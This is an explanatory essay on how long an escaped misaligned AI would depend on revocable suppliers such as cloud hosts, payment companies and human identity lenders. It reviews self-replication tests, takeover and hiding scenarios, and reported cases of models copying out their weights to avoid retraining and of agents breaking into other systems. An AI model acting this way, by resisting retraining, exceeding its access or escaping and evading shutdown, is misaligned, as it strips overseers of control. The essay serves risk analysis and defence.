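# The window of dependence before a misaligned AI controls its own infrastructure

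## What an AI needs in order to keep running, and who supplies it

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. If such a system escaped from the company that built it, it would at first run on other people's machines, pay its bills through other people's payment systems, and rely on people for anything that requires physical work or a legal identity. Each of these suppliers can withdraw, and the dependence window is the period in which their withdrawal would stop the AI from running. The length of the window matters because an AI that later acquired its own hardware, money or loyal helpers might keep running after the suppliers withdrew.

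Most misalignment falls far short of escape. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any tendency to behave against the intentions of developers, users or society, and one of its examples is an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail. Ordinary training can produce such tendencies. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An AI could also start guarding its servers without anything like a will to live. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* argues that any capable agent with a long-term objective may have reason to hold on to its computing power, money and credentials, because losing them would get in the way of the objective.

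### Why a model costs something every hour

A model is stored as a file of weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it. The file does nothing while it sits on a disk, and storing it costs very little. To produce even one word, processors have to read through the weights and do an enormous amount of multiplication, then repeat the process for the next word. These processors are mostly GPUs, chips that carry out many such operations at once. The chips and the time on them are usually called compute. GPUs draw power and give off heat for as long as they work, and providers that rent them out by the hour usually charge for idle hours too.

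Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, put the bill into a formula. Their subject is the agent that pays its own way (an agent being a model plus the software that lets it browse, run programs and send messages). Over a day or a week its operating cost is

$$C_{op} = C_{inf} + C_{tool} + C_{cloud} + C_{tx} + C_{retry}$$

where the terms stand for running the model, outside tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and the work that failures and retries waste. The agent funds itself once its expected revenue over the same period is at least as large as this cost. Below that line it eats into whatever balance it has. The sum can be small: Qu and colleagues mention a reported figure of about one dollar an hour for one model, MiniMax M2.5, in certain configurations. Some agent software costs far more to run, and the largest models occupy many GPUs at once.

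An AI agent's owner supplies its accounts, compute and means of payment, and can stop it by shutting down a process or revoking a password. An escaped model would have to find other sources for all three.

### An invented case

Suppose a copy of a model has escaped from its developer. It runs on one eight-GPU server, which it rents from a cloud company for 20 dollars an hour, or 480 dollars a day. It earns about 520 dollars a day doing small programming jobs through an online freelance marketplace. The money passes through an online payment account that a man called Tomas opened in his own name. Tomas has never met his employer. He believes he does paperwork for a small software firm with a foreign owner, and he occasionally gets a modest fee for it. The account holds 4,800 dollars, enough to pay the rent for ten days.

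All of this is made up, including the figures. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) divides the real events of 2026 into cases where AI agents broke into other people's systems and cases where they broke out of their own confinement. In October, Sourbut writes that full escape is still hypothetical but perhaps near.

### The inputs, one by one

The cloud company owns the processors. Its staff can end the rental, and the model then stops within moments, no matter how much money is in Tomas's account. A copy of the weights on another disk would survive, though, and could start again on any machine somebody gave it. An agent can also get processing power in other ways. It can send its questions to a model that another company runs, and that company can cut it off by cancelling its access. Or it can run on a machine it has broken into, whose owner supplies the processors unknowingly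 and can cut off the supply by cleaning or unplugging the machine.

A model running on a rented server depends on the power company for electricity, but the company is close to useless for stopping it. The company sells power to the data centre, which houses many customers' servers, and has no dealings with the model. It could disconnect the building, but that would also shut down every other customer's machines, and not immediately, because large data centres keep batteries and generators for outages. The data centre's operator, by contrast, can switch off a single rack.

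The data centre buys its network connections from telecommunications carriers. A carrier or the operator can block the server's traffic. The model would keep running, but it could not take jobs, send Tomas instructions or copy itself elsewhere, and its income would end that day. The model also relies on several smaller suppliers that it reaches over the network, such as the company that hosts its email and the freelance marketplace, which can close its profile.

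Money comes from the marketplace's customers and moves through a payment company and a bank, either of which can freeze the account. This is slower than shutting down the server, because the model keeps running until the cloud company notices an unpaid bill and acts on it, which might take days or weeks depending on the rental terms. Cryptocurrency partly removes this dependence. Whoever holds the secret key to a cryptographic wallet controls the funds, and Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable such a wallet at the level of the underlying protocol. However, a cloud company can still refuse to accept cryptocurrency.

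Legal identity is the least physical of the inputs and may be the hardest for an AI to obtain. Banks and many cloud providers and marketplaces require a customer to be a person or a registered company. An AI is neither, so Qu and colleagues expect it to have great trouble with ordinary banking. In *OpenLife* (2026), six agents had to earn their own budgets and had no assigned task beyond their own persistence, but people still opened their accounts, repaired failures and made the changes the agents asked for. *OpenLife*'s explanation is that an agent cannot yet obtain an identity, a wallet or standing on its own. (The wallet looks like the weak item on that list, since a cryptographic wallet takes so little to set up.) An identity has two suppliers, the state that issues the document and the person who lends it out. A lender such as Tomas can close the account or go to the police. The payment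 company can also ask him to prove again who he is and explain what the money is for, and he may not have a good answer.

In November 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warned of "sovereign agents", AI systems that would obtain their own compute, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Its proposals target the same places. They include new laws to strengthen identity checks, cybersecurity and payment systems, according to Novosti's *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*.

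The AI also needs people to do physical work, because drives fail, fans clog, and somebody has to replace parts at the rack. In the invented case, that person is a technician employed by the data centre, whose wages make up a small part of the 20 dollars an hour and who does not know which customer's program runs on which machine. The technician can refuse to do the repair, or the employer can tell the technician to leave the machine alone. Tomas also does a little physical work when he holds his identity card up to a camera. Whether machines could ever do all such work, including making the parts, is a much larger question than how to keep one server running.

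### Revocable services, chokepoints and the window

A revocable service is something an outside party supplies and can stop supplying. Everything in the inventory, from the server to Tomas's name, is a revocable service.

A chokepoint is, more narrowly, a service that the AI needs and that so few parties supply that losing it would stop or cripple the AI. Many companies rent out GPUs, so no single one is a chokepoint for an AI that can switch to another. In the example, Tomas's help is a chokepoint because the rental and the income both depend on an account in his name, and the model has no other name to use. If the model hired nine more people on the same terms, Tomas could still withdraw his help just as easily, but it would no longer be a chokepoint.

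Qu and colleagues describe the same shift as a ladder. On the lowest rung a sponsor pays for everything. One rung up, the agent covers its own costs but still depends on a particular host or an account that requires identity, which they too call a choke point. Next come agents that can set up copies of themselves on new servers, and for these the condition of survival is a race:

$$\lambda_{spawn} > \lambda_{takedown}$$

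The agent starts new copies faster than anyone shuts old ones down. If defenders close three of its servers a day and it opens four, every single shutdown succeeds, and at the end of the week the AI has seven servers more than it had at the start. (The top rung adds the ability to revise its own methods as platforms change their rules.)

An AI that is winning such a race still runs on services that its providers can revoke. The dependence window is still open, because the AI would stop if all its providers cut it off at once. But no single provider could stop it, and the providers may not know that they share a customer. An open window does not guarantee that anyone is able to carry out a joint cutoff, or has noticed a reason to.

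The model on a single server is a simpler case. It is still in the window of dependence, because one employee of the cloud company could shut down the server within hours.

### Where the question comes from, and how things stood in 2026

The question took its present shape in 2023, in work that is now history as far as its test results go. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, defined a capability that they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". They worked at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. On their definition an AI has the capability to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

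- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

The first two items are the loop that the hypothetical model repeats every day. Both depend on suppliers, because freelance work requires a client and buying compute requires a seller, and either can refuse. The researchers deliberately left escape off the list because they wanted a threshold that would still bound the risk if someone leaked or stole the weights.

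The testers' four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early Claude, were far from capable of autonomous replication. They completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack. They often failed to create an email account, and for most tasks the testers gave them the credentials. The concept remained in use after those models. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks listed autonomous replication as a capability that requires safeguards.

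In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged long-term autonomous operation "not yet feasible" because agents reliably failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and often could not adapt to surprises. They added that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for access to cloud computing. But they also noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

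A year of rapid developments has tested that verdict. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* had cited METR for a doubling time of roughly four months. Over the summer, agents in training and evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a September 2026 United Nations brief on the incident by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. It warns that halting these agents does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

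According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic said on 12 October that it thought small models might replicate on their own by the end of 2026. Its researchers had found that these models could manage the separate steps of replication but struggled with the whole sequence. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", while Jessica Ji of Georgetown University called the likelihood unknown and "not zero", as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

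None of these later statements describes an AI that has supported itself unaided for long, so the February judgement is older but still unrefuted. Anthropic's scenario does change the list of suppliers, because its small models would run on hijacked household devices such as cheap television boxes. A model running on these devices would pay no rent and would not need Tomas. The people who could switch it off would be the devices' thousands of owners, who had never agreed to supply anything.

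## The argument that defenders' leverage is temporary

In the invented case, one employee of the cloud company could stop the model within hours. The argument for acting early starts there, and adds that the same employee might no longer be able to stop it a year later. Call anyone who tries to stop the AI a defender, whether that is its developer, a supplier, the police or a government. The argument then has five premises:

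1. The AI needs inputs that it cannot produce for itself.
2. Outside parties supply these inputs and can refuse to go on supplying them.
3. If they refused, the AI would stop, because it could not get replacements in time.
4. Defenders can learn of the AI and act before it has found replacements.
5. Once the AI has its own hardware, funds or loyal partners, refusal no longer stops it.

The conclusion is that defenders' leverage is temporary and that they must use it early. In premise 5, a loyal partner is someone who keeps helping the AI after learning what it is and hearing an order to stop. Tomas does not qualify, since he thinks he works for a software firm.

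### Which premises are matters of fact

Premise 1 is close to a conceptual truth, since no program runs without a machine. The factual part is that the AI could not build and run the machines itself, and no AI of 2026 is close to being able to.

Half of premise 2 follows from premise 1, because if the AI has something it needs and could not make, somebody supplied it, knowingly or not. The other half, whether the supplier can refuse, is a factual question that depends on contracts, the law and the country where the server is located.

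Premise 3 is an empirical claim about two lengths of time. Let $t_{run}$ be the time the AI keeps running after a supplier refuses, and $t_{rep}$ the time it needs to arrange a replacement. The refusal stops the AI if

$$t_{rep} > t_{run}$$

If the cloud company ends the rental, $t_{run}$ is a few seconds. A model that is not running cannot look for another server, so it would need to have arranged a replacement beforehand. Suppose instead that the payment company freezes Tomas's account, and the cloud company takes two weeks to act on the unpaid bill. If the model needs nine days to find someone else who will open an account, it keeps running. So the premise can hold for one supplier but not for another at the same time.

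Premise 4 is entirely empirical, and it goes out of date faster than the others because it can hold for one model but not for its successor.

Part of premise 5 is true by definition, because a loyal partner is someone who won't obey an order to stop. It is not yet known whether an AI with such a partner, or with its own server, would also be out of everyone else's reach. The server would still need electricity and repairs, and one of the three acquisitions may not be enough without the others.

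To conclude that defenders' leverage is temporary, the argument also needs an empirical premise that an AI left alone would eventually become independent. Premise 5 describes what would happen if the AI acquired these things, but none of the five premises includes the claim that it ever would. Someone could accept all five and still expect every escaped AI to stay poor and dependent until somebody shut it down.

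### Where the argument comes from

Most parts of this argument already appear in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, sets out his takeover scenario in four phases. In the first, researchers build an early AI that helps to improve itself. In the second, the AI takes over most of that work, and its abilities increase rapidly. In the third, it prepares covertly by making a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and escaping from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only in the last phase.

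The covert phase is a dependence window, since the AI still needs money and people to do physical work for it (Bostrom thought one compliant helper would probably be enough). But people have little chance of using the window, because Bostrom's AI has by then developed "superpowers" in fields such as strategy, hacking and persuasion, a word he reserves for abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined. In effect, he accepts premise 5 and denies premise 4. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review the same summary quotes, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. If Davis is right, an AI could be brilliant and still depend for a long time on the people who control its servers.

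Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, took superintelligence out of the story in 2022. His AIs are roughly as able as people, but there are a great many of them. He assumed that training the first such system would take about $10^{30}$ calculations and that running one copy would take about $10^{14}$ a second. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\ \text{per second}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

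so the computing power that trained the system could also run about 300 million copies for a year each. These are rough guesses about a system of the 2030s. Karnofsky granted that people could unplug the servers, and that this would make life harder for the AIs. He expected them to look for property that was safe from shutdown, for instance through human allies who would rent or own it on paper, and he thought a modest amount might be enough. That is already premise 5, without the assumption that the AI outwits everybody.

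Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, warned of a point of no return and named an AI's ability to pay for its own processors as one of the main variables. An AI with that ability might multiply, though Segerie expected the numbers to level off. If the AI could also hide and resist shutdown, Segerie put the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60 percent. Segerie guessed that between six months and five years remained, and the lower end of that range passed in late 2024.

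A critic answered that escaped AIs of roughly human ability would live at the fringes of society, constantly fighting off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading companies improve their models, with far less computing power. The critic thought such an AI might survive for a while but would fall further behind every month. The critic conceded that an escaped superintelligent system would be dangerous.

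Other participants in the forum debate asked whether anyone at Amazon would act, or have the right to, if a caller reported that an escaped model was running on the company's servers. One replied that staff would take a report of a nonpaying customer more seriously than a report that a paying customer was an escaped AI. Others thought shutdown would be the easy part once somebody had clearly identified the model. Hacking or fraud would give the authorities a reason to step in, and Amazon could drop the customer over the bad publicity alone. One participant suggested that even an AI that earned its money honestly and paid its bills might be shut down through pressure from the card companies or a copyright claim over its training data.

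Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, gave a short version of this argument in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026), Aguirre describes an AI that finds a way to run on a cloud company's hardware instead of its developer's. "So now there's no one to turn you off", he says, because either the AI is paying for the service or the people who pay do not know it is there.

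As stated, this places independence too early. An AI can still lose a rented server or a hacked machine. Aguirre describes a world in which nobody has noticed a reason to act, because the cloud company has been paid and the owner of the hacked machine sees nothing wrong. In that world premise 4 has failed, but premise 5 does not yet apply. The difference matters because a defender who finds out late could still stop Aguirre's AI.

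John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the scenario "completely unrealistic" in the same article, because the most capable models need massive data centres to run and few places could host them. He also told CBS News, in *Could AI really take over the internet?*, that an AI would need human help to get much more computing power. Both remarks support premise 3, since replacement hosts are hard to find if few exist. But they concern the largest models, while Anthropic's October warning was about small models on household devices.

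### An AI that hides

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject premise 4. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a smarter-than-human AI has a strong incentive to wait and conceal its plans until nobody can respond. By the time its operators notice an escape, it could be running elsewhere, perhaps in a rogue state's data centre or as smaller copies on stolen computers. Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that the wait could last years or decades, during which the AI gathers resources and influence. If these writers are right, defenders' leverage is still temporary, but defenders never get to use it.

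One reply comes from tests of existing systems. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text, and described how they monitored internal AI use. METR assessed whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity for a rogue deployment, which is a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small deployment, but lacked the means to make it highly robust. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes more specifically that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, or kept one running through a high-priority effort to shut it down.

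That is decent evidence for premise 4 as of last spring, but it has limits, several of which METR acknowledges. Companies could leave the exercise silently and could redact what they had disclosed. An active investigation also requires that someone already suspects something, which a hidden AI would try to prevent. And METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, so the finding was not meant to hold for long.

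The other reply is that hiding conflicts with gathering resources. An AI that does nothing suspicious leaves no trace, but it also gains nothing beyond what people give it. Once it rents servers or recruits helpers, there are invoices and witnesses. Waiting is also risky. Yampolskiy points to an AI's possible immortality, and a file of weights can last for decades, but a company may retire the model long before that for ordinary commercial reasons, and the model cannot plan while it is not running.

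Yudkowsky and Soares can answer the first of these points, because a clever enough AI would foresee the traces too. The disagreement then depends on which systems try first. Yudkowsky and Soares report that companies had repeatedly seen models plan to steal their own weights and had found reasons to dismiss each incident. Those models were bad at hiding. If more models like them come first, defenders will get warnings, and premise 4 depends on whether they act on them. If the first serious attempt comes from a model that hides well, defenders may get no warning. The incidents so far cannot show which will happen, because a record of only the AIs that were caught would look the same in either case.

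### Suppliers who would rather not refuse

A supplier may be able to cut the AI off but choose not to. The hypothetical model's rent is about $175,000 a year, which a large cloud company could easily give up to protect its reputation. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a harder case, in which the developer depends on the AI for revenue. They observe that it is hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams. If hospitals, banks and government offices had also built their work around the model, shutting it down would hurt many innocent people.

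The usual reply is that a government can order a company to do what it will not do voluntarily, though this works better against one server than against a product that the government's own offices use every day. A better reply is that an AI is unlikely to become indispensable while it is hiding, because people come to depend on systems they know by name, and those normally run with their developer's permission. A supplier that shut down an escaped AI on a rented server would lose only one customer's rent, so an official letter would probably be enough to make it act.

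So this objection weakens premise 2 only slightly for an escaped AI, but considerably for one that has never escaped. People did halt the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer, but this is weak evidence here because the agents were running in training and evaluation, where stopping them cut off no paying customers.

### Power gained without leaving

The critic who thought escaped AIs would struggle at the fringes worried instead about the millions of other models that companies would meanwhile be running on purpose, some of them on very sensitive work such as AI research itself. Any of these could be misaligned, and none would need to rent a server, pay a bill or find someone like Tomas. Karnofsky had considered a similar case, in which AIs appear to work for the company while using its servers for their own ends. Identity checks at banks and cloud companies would not prevent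 this. The developer also has the computing power that could run the 300 million copies in his calculation, and an AI that escaped to rented machines would leave almost all of it behind.

The premises still hold if the developer counts as an outside party, since it is outside the AI. It supplies the processors and electricity and can refuse both. In principle, this is a very tight chokepoint, because a single supplier has full access to the machines. METR's finding that a high-priority shutdown effort by developers would have succeeded in early 2026 concerns this situation.

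The rescue has a drawback. When the AI runs on a rented server, the cloud company, the payment company, Tomas and the police can each act without the others' consent. When it runs inside the developer, stopping it depends on one organisation, which may have commercial reasons to ignore the problem and may use copies of the same model to write its security software or read its logs. Premise 5 is also incomplete. An AI inside the developer could still rely on other people's hardware and money, have no loyal partner, and yet become impossible to stop if the people entitled to stop it no longer knew what was running or no longer controlled the switches. The argument needs to include this additional way for leverage to end, in which the AI gains control over the decision to refuse.

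### Dependence by degrees

Some critics of takeover stories doubt that there is a particular day when the AI crosses the line implied by "no longer works" in premise 5. If AIs gain power gradually, there may be a long period in which they could do without some suppliers but not others, and in which fighting people is riskier than trading with them. An AI that could earn money lawfully might grow rich while continuing to cooperate with people. It might even want to keep property law strong, because in a world where AIs rob people, a newer AI could rob it too.

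That there is no sharp line seems right. Suppose the invented model bought one server and went on renting nine. The cloud company could then shut down nine-tenths of its operation where it used to be able to shut down all of it. If the model bought a second server, the share would fall again. Leverage that shrinks in this way is still temporary, so the conclusion survives, but "early" becomes a matter of more or less and defenders lose the idea of a deadline. (They may find it harder to act without one, because no single purchase looks like the moment to intervene.)

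The claim about bargaining is more contentious. A dependent AI has reason to make a deal, but it is unclear what would make it keep the deal once its suppliers could do it little harm by refusing to cooperate. Optimists answer that AIs would need a stable legal system for their own dealings, and that this system would also protect people's property and pensions. Pessimists answer that AIs could uphold the law among themselves and exclude people from it, as powerful groups of humans have often done to weaker ones. No evidence yet bears directly on either answer. Both sides can agree that people would get better terms while the AI still needed them.

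If defenders immediately shut down every escaped AI they find, an AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason to hide. A few might come forward if defenders sometimes offered terms, though defenders would not know the aims of the AIs they were bargaining with. The cloud company could let the hypothetical model stay on its server on condition that inspectors read everything it sends and receives. Ending the rental later would still shut the model down, unless it had bought its own server in the meantime.

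## Hardware: rented, stolen or owned

If the model in the invented case had bought its server, the cloud company would have nothing left to cancel. Somebody else might still be able to stop it, depending on where the server stands and who can get into the room. An AI can also run on a machine whose owner has no idea that it is there. (The law does not let an AI own property, so an AI "owns" a machine here if a person or company acting for it holds the title.)

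### Four relations to a machine

The times in the table are rough, and they start when somebody has decided to act.

| The AI's relation to the machine | Who can end it | How fast | What they must know first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents it | The cloud company | Moments | Which customer is the AI |
| Runs on it without the owner's knowledge | The owner, or anyone who can unplug it | Minutes for one machine, possibly years for many thousands | That something is wrong with the machine, and sometimes not even that |
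| Owns it, in someone else's building | The building's operator, or the police | Minutes to cut the power, days or more to seize the machine | Which rack it is in, and whose it is |
| Owns it, in premises its partners control | The partners, the police or the power company | Moments for the partners, days or more for the others | The address |

Renting gives outsiders the most power over the AI, because a cloud company can monitor or impersonate it as well as switch off the machine. *VET Your Agent* (2025), a paper about proving which actions really came from an agent, argues that an agent is autonomous only in name while the operator of its host can override it, impersonate it or manipulate its output. A suspicious cloud company could keep the invented model running for a week and watch it, or write to Tomas while posing as the model. But the company has no reason to be suspicious, because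 it sees only a customer called Tomas who pays on time.

A hijacked machine is neither rented nor owned by the AI using it. No seller can revoke the AI's access, but the AI doesn't control the machine either, because the owner can end the arrangement without ever learning about the AI, for instance by replacing an old television box or reinstalling a server during routine maintenance. An AI running on hijacked machines would therefore lose some every week and have to take over new ones at least as fast. In at least one small case, an agent has used computing power without permission. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* mentions a December 2025 paper by scientists linked to Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company, that describes an experimental agent breaking out of its test environment and mining cryptocurrency without authorization.

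Many data centres also let customers bring their own machines and charge them for space, power and a network connection. The operator can cut the power to such a machine about as quickly as a cloud company can end a rental, but the customer, unlike someone renting a server, can then collect the machine and plug it in somewhere else. In the terms of premise 3, $t_{run}$ is still close to zero, but $t_{rep}$ is now the time it takes to find a new room, which may be much shorter than the time it takes to find a new server. To take the machine away for good, the police would have to seize it, which usually requires a court's permission.

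The power company, nearly useless against a rented server, can do more if the server is in a private building that the AI's partners control. Such a building has its own connection, which the company can cut without harming anyone else, though a generator would delay the effect. Someone would first have to find the building. An AI also needs a lot of money to buy its own server. If an eight-GPU server costs 250,000 dollars (another invented figure), the model in the example, which has 40 dollars a day left after paying its rent, would have to save for seventeen years.

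### How many GPUs a model needs

Not every model can use all four arrangements, because large models do not fit on most machines. To produce text at a useful speed, a model needs all of its weights in fast memory at once. The minimum number of GPUs is

$$N = \frac{P \times b}{M}$$

rounded up, where $P$ is the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights file), $b$ is the number of bytes that store each parameter and $M$ is the memory of one GPU. The H100, a common data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, has 80 gigabytes.

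Take Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from Alibaba with 122 billion parameters. At one byte each, the weights fill about 122 gigabytes, and

$$\frac{122}{80} \approx 1.5$$

so the model needs two H100s. That agrees with *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, whose authors ran it on exactly two and measured the weights at about 119 gigabytes. They put the rent for such a pair at 5 to 8 dollars an hour. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on a single GPU that rents for 1 to 2 dollars an hour.

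The leading companies do not usually publish the size of their best models, so participants in the online debate about escaped AIs worked with a guess of 10 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters would take up 10,000 gigabytes, which is the memory of 125 H100s, or sixteen servers like the one in the invented case. Engineers can store each parameter in half a byte, which reduces quality somewhat but halves the number of servers to eight. These are minimums, because a working model also needs memory for the text it is processing. The servers also have to exchange data for every word. One participant estimated that about twenty servers with ordinary data-centre connections between them could probably run the model, but only barely.

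At the invented price of 20 dollars an hour for each server, sixteen servers would cost 7,680 dollars a day, against an income of 520. So the hypothetical model cannot be of frontier size. It has 640 gigabytes to live in if its eight GPUs are H100s, which is plenty for the open-weight models in recent replication tests. (An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download.)

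### Tests of self-replication

An AI that can copy itself to another machine loses less from any single shutdown. Researchers have tested this ability since 2023, but their success rates mean little unless readers know what they gave the AI.

Early tests at Fudan University in Shanghai gave the models almost everything they needed to copy themselves. In 2024 the university's researchers announced that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by making running copies of themselves, Llama 3.1 70B in 50 percent of trials and Qwen 2.5 72B in 90 percent. According to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a commentary that also points out gaps in the statistics, the copies ran on a separate file system. The models did not have to rent or break into anything. In 2025 Pan and colleagues, also at Fudan, reported a 70 percent success rate for a model with 32 billion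 parameters, which again had direct access to the target. Both studies tested whether models could copy files and start a program, which is routine work for a system administrator.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined the other steps one at a time. Its RepliBench (2025) has twenty families of tasks, which cover obtaining resources, getting hold of weights, installing them on new machines and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 percent on fifteen of the twenty. That sounds like more than it is, because the score counts a task as solved if any one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds once in fifteen tries reaches 50 percent:

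$$1 - \left(\tfrac{14}{15}\right)^{10} \approx 0.50$$

An escaped model might get ten tries at installing software. It would probably not get ten tries at deceiving the same bank.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks eleven of the twenty evaluations over time. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Models did best at obtaining money and compute and worse at copying themselves onto the compute and keeping access to it. The institute still thought real-world success unlikely, because the tasks are simplified and a real attempt would have to string the steps together without anyone noticing. For example, a model that completed each of four stages 60 percent of the time would complete all four in about 13 percent of attempts,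 if the stages were independent and it had one try at each.

Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, tested some of the steps together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. An AI agent had to break into another computer, install a working model there and check that it answered. In runs where the model did not refuse the task, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 9 times out of 47 (19 percent) and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B 16 times out of 48 (33 percent). Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 29 times out of 36 (81 percent). Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded 2 times out of 36. In one demonstration, the researchers gave a single instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B in Canada, and it spread through the United States and Finland to India in 2 hours and 41 minutes.

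Palisade's researchers acknowledge that they made the task easier. They told the agent to replicate and named the target. Each target already had suitable GPUs and one planted weakness that was easy to exploit, with no defences behind it. The researchers think finding such machines on the open internet would probably be the main obstacle, but they did not test this. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's instead.

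Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who was not involved, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He also doubted that a large model could travel unnoticed, saying in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network at every step is easy to notice. Palisade answers that large transfers are routine in places that run AI models. That seems right for AI companies and their data centres, which also have most of the suitable machines. The argument does not apply to an ordinary company's network, but such a network rarely has the GPUs a large model needs.

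Palisade also built a simulator that applies the measured speeds and success rates to an unlimited supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* reports that the simulation produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. That works out to a doubling about every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. The figure is so high mainly because the simulator assumes unlimited targets, whereas few machines on the internet have the right GPUs and fewer still are badly defended.

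Cheap household devices are numerous and often badly protected, so Anthropic tested whether AI models could spread across them. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Spreading from device to device was harder, and of the open-weight models they tested, only GLM-5.2, a large Chinese model, completed the whole cycle. It reached all eight test devices in four out of five trials, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026), a hostile account that quotes the study at length. The devices were emulated and had been left open to intrusion. GLM-5.2 was also far too big to run on them, so it stayed on a separate server and installed a small model on each.

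In both 2026 studies, the highest success rates came from large models installing small ones. The program that spread was weaker and might not share the original's aims. Nobody has yet shown a frontier model moving itself to a machine it has broken into, and the memory calculation suggests why that would be hard. But small models are becoming more capable. Palisade tested two Qwen models of the same size, one a generation older. The older model never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while the newer one did in 4 of 31.

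The household devices are also extremely weak. Anthropic's researchers bought fifteen television boxes for about 55 dollars each and ran one 26-billion-parameter model across all of them. It produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly a word every three seconds. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, gives Anthropic's estimate for a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a real network of hijacked devices. Such a fleet could hold about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of at most about 40 H100s. At Palisade's prices, anyone with a payment card could rent the same power for 100 to 160 dollars an hour. The fleet would also grow slowly, because setting up a model on a device took the smaller model 28 to 51 hours.

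None of these tests measures whether a model would try to replicate without instructions. Palisade's paper collects evidence on that from separate experiments. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80 percent of trials after training on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without those documents, the rate was 0.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of machines. The UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempt in its evaluations by late 2025. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the situation, and researchers deliberately built the situations that produced it.

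### Identity checks

An AI must pass the provider's identity check to rent a machine. The International AI Safety Report judged in February 2026 that models could not reliably do this. The performance figures printed beside that judgement came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then nearly a year old, and GPT-4o, which was older. The figures are somewhat at odds with the judgement, because both models did well on tasks about obtaining compute and less evenly on the rest.

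The UK institute's tasks include passing identity checks for financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. In its later results, which are consistent with those figures, obtaining compute was among the things models did best. One explanation is that the institute's tasks are simpler than a real check. Another is that buying compute is mostly form-filling, which models do well, so a high average can hide one step they fail. Neither of the 2026 replication studies settles the question, because their agents took over machines and didn't need to rent any. The February finding is therefore the most recent direct statement on this, and it is based on models that are now several generations old.

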